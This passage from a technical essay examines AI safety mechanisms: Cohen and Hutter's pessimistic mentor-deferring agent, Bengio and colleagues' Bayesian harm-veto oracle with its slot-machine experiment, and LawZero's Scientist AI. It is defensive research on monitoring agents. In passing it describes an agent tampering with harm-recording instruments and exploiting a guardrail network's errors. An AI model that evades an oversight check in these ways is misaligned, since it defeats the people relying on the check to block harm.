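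*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that gap. Its agent ranks world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. The mentor acts if its expected reward under the sampled models exceeds the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero for every plan.

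Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably never causes an event for the first time. Let E be some catastrophe, which nobody has to describe to the agent. Consider a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the data fit this gloomy model exactly as well as the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities, c, never changes. The true model's posterior probability rarely falls far below its prior w, as the derivation for the Bayesian oracle below shows. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model therefore stays among those the agent considers. In that model any action that causes E is worth nothing, so the agent picks another or defers. The probability that it ever breaks this rule is at most

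(1 − β) / (c·w).

In practice, β has to be extremely close to 1. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would help, because the posterior from that period becomes the new prior. The limit on 1 − β could be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁶ if this raised w to 1/2.

The agent can do better than its mentor. If heads pays 1, tails pays 1/2 and the mentor picks by tossing a coin, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. But the proof applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent is as unlikely to be the first to cure a disease as the first to cause a disaster. The mentor also has to be trustworthy, since nothing stops the mentor from causing E.

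The computation is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the performance results apply only in the limit. The set must also contain both the true world and the gloomy version of it. To ensure that it contains the gloomy version, Cohen and Hutter include every model below a certain level of computational complexity, which makes the computation even harder.

### A veto based on the worst plausible theory

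*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety check that is separate from the agent. An AI agent proposes actions, and a Bayesian oracle estimates the probability that each would cause harm. The oracle blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit C.

The oracle considers many theories of the world, one of which is true. It can't identify the true one, so it needs an upper bound on the harm that the true one predicts. Let p be the true theory's current posterior probability. After an observation z, Bayes' rule gives

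p′ = p × P\*(z) / M(z),

where P\*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and M(z) is its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. So 1/p′ equals 1/p × M(z)/P\*(z). To find its average, multiply by P\*(z), the true frequency of z, and add up over all possible observations. P\*(z) cancels, the M(z) add up to at most 1, and the average of 1/p′ is at most 1/p.

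For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the only other theory is that it lands heads three quarters of the time. With equal priors, the fair theory's probability p starts at 1/2, so 1/p starts at 2. Heads lowers p to 0.4 and tails raises it to 2/3, so 1/p becomes 2.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, and its average is still 2.

A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. Otherwise someone could buy it like a share, sell once its price had multiplied by c, and expect a profit. One divided by the true theory's posterior is such a quantity, so setting c = 1/δ shows that the posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the prior is 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never drops below 0.5%, however long the run lasts.

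The oracle can ignore very improbable theories. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is on the list, the highest harm estimate from any listed theory is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

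| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm | Kept if α is 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 4% | 30% | Yes |
| 4 | 1% | 90% | No |

In this invented example, the average estimate is 2.3%, so an oracle that used the average with a limit of 5% would allow the action. The cautious oracle's estimate is 30%, so it blocks the action. With an α of 0.02 and a δ of 10%, the guarantee holds only if the true theory started with a probability above 20%. A lower α would include theory 4 and raise the estimate to 90%.

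Bengio and colleagues also give a bound for independent observations from a fixed source. In this setting, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, and the oracle can use the single theory with the highest product of posterior and harm estimate. But the bound holds only after enough data, and the proof doesn't establish how much is needed. An agent that learns as it acts also changes the source of its data, which the bound assumes is fixed.

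### The exploding slot machine

The experiment used a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a random subset of ten possible features, and its average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so the oracle could compute the posterior exactly. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, but the machine exploded, ending the episode, whenever a reward exceeded a threshold set at about the best arm's average reward. The arm with the highest average reward was therefore usually the most likely to cause an explosion.

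Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each type of veto. An episode also ended if the veto blocked every arm.

| Harm estimate used for the veto | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability | Almost no explosions with a low limit C, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over all theories | No explosions with a low C, frequent ones with a higher C, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
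| Worst theory on the list, α near 0 | Few explosions, but almost every action blocked and little reward |
| Worst theory on the list, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Worst theory on the list, α near 1 | Few actions blocked and frequent explosions |
| Single cautious theory, from the bound for independent data | About as restrictive as the list with a low α |

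The failures at C = 0.1 come from risk accumulating over repeated pulls, not from wrong estimates. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. As with the load tests, C limits the risk of each action, but not the total risk over the run. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require a C of about 0.002.

Every hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with a δ of 5% needs an α below 0.00005, and an α above about 0.001 gives no guarantee. The settings that the proof supports probably blocked almost everything. In a separate test without a veto, the estimate at a high α was often above the true probability, but mainly for less dangerous arms. It was usually too low for arms with a 50% chance of exploding.

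### What the bound requires

The proof requires the true theory to be among those the oracle considers. Bengio and colleagues use another coin to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only two theories give heads a probability of 3/4 and 1/4. Chance runs of heads and tails will then make each theory look almost certain at some times and almost impossible at others, forever. If one theory rated an action safe and the other rated it deadly, chance would determine whether the action was vetoed at any given time.

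In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio notes that including a wrong theory in the list only makes the oracle more cautious, while leaving out a correct one can make it confidently wrong about harm. He proposes training the system on all the theories in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only those that humans have also missed. This is a sensible minimum, but a new kind of AI agent might well do harm in ways nobody has yet described.

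The oracle also needs a definition of harm. Mathematically, harm is a variable equal to either 1 or 0, and Bengio and colleagues leave open where the data about it would come from. In his post, Bengio suggests describing harm in ordinary language, for instance with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and treating each plausible interpretation as a separate theory. The veto would then apply if the result were harmful under any of these interpretations.

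Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the instruments record it. As long as the instruments work, both theories make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. If an agent tampers with the instruments, the data favour the second theory, and the oracle may learn to ignore unrecorded harm. But both theories should still be under consideration before the first tampering, so the oracle can block it if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

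Excessive caution is also a problem, because simple theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's method.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for realistic theories, so the plan is to train a neural network to produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Bengio's post acknowledges that such a network can miss a correct theory without any sign of the error, because theories to which it assigns a low probability rarely appear in its samples. The Alignment Project, a research fund, lists a related open problem. For GFlowNets, a leading method for training such networks, researchers lack an efficient way to check how close the result is to the right distribution. The agent might also learn to propose actions that exploit the network's mistakes,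 which the bound does not cover.

### Scientist AI in late 2026

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build such a system, called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's November 2026 feature *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it.

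The central component is a predictor whose sole aim is to model the world accurately and which is never trained to act in it (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*). In LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. The UK AI Security Institute, which is helping to fund the work, says in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the system is meant to track where its data come from and how far to trust them, so that it can separate facts from opinions.

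*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, mid-2026) presents a formal safety argument for the design. The argument concerns implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that a system picks up in training although nobody specified it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a new mathematical framework for AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own.

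This addresses the danger that the guardrail itself might have aims, which the oracle paper mostly sets aside. It still requires a complete list of theories, a usable definition of harm and a good approximation to the posterior. As of November 2026, Scientist AI was still being built, and going from 1,024 hidden lists to theories of the whole world is a very large step.

### Measuring in order to lift a veto

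None of this work combines the oracle's veto with choosing what to measure next. The oracle only accepts or rejects what the agent proposes, and the agent in the experiment was seeking reward. Bengio's post calls for exploration, but of hypotheses in the computer rather than actions in the world. SafeMDP chooses informative measurements within a safety limit, but only for one Gaussian process with known transitions. Mentee uses the EIG to decide when to ask for help, but has no veto.

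An agent should be able to pick the permitted action with the highest expected information gain (EIG) without weakening the limit on how far the true theory's posterior can fall. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the proof, that limit holds however the agent chooses its actions.

Suppose an arm of the slot machine is either harmless or certain to explode, with equal probability. Pulling it would give 1 bit of information, but the oracle forbids the pull. A sensor that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits per reading at no risk. After two readings of "harmless", the probability that the arm is explosive is 1.2%. With an α of 0.02, the theory that it is explosive then drops off the list, and the agent may pull the arm. If the arm is explosive, the chance that "harmless" readings ever outnumber "explosive" ones by two is also 1.2%, below the 4% that the bound allows for this α. If there is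 no sensor and no other safe way to tell the two theories apart, the veto is permanent, just as the cap of 1/5 ended the load tests at load 4.
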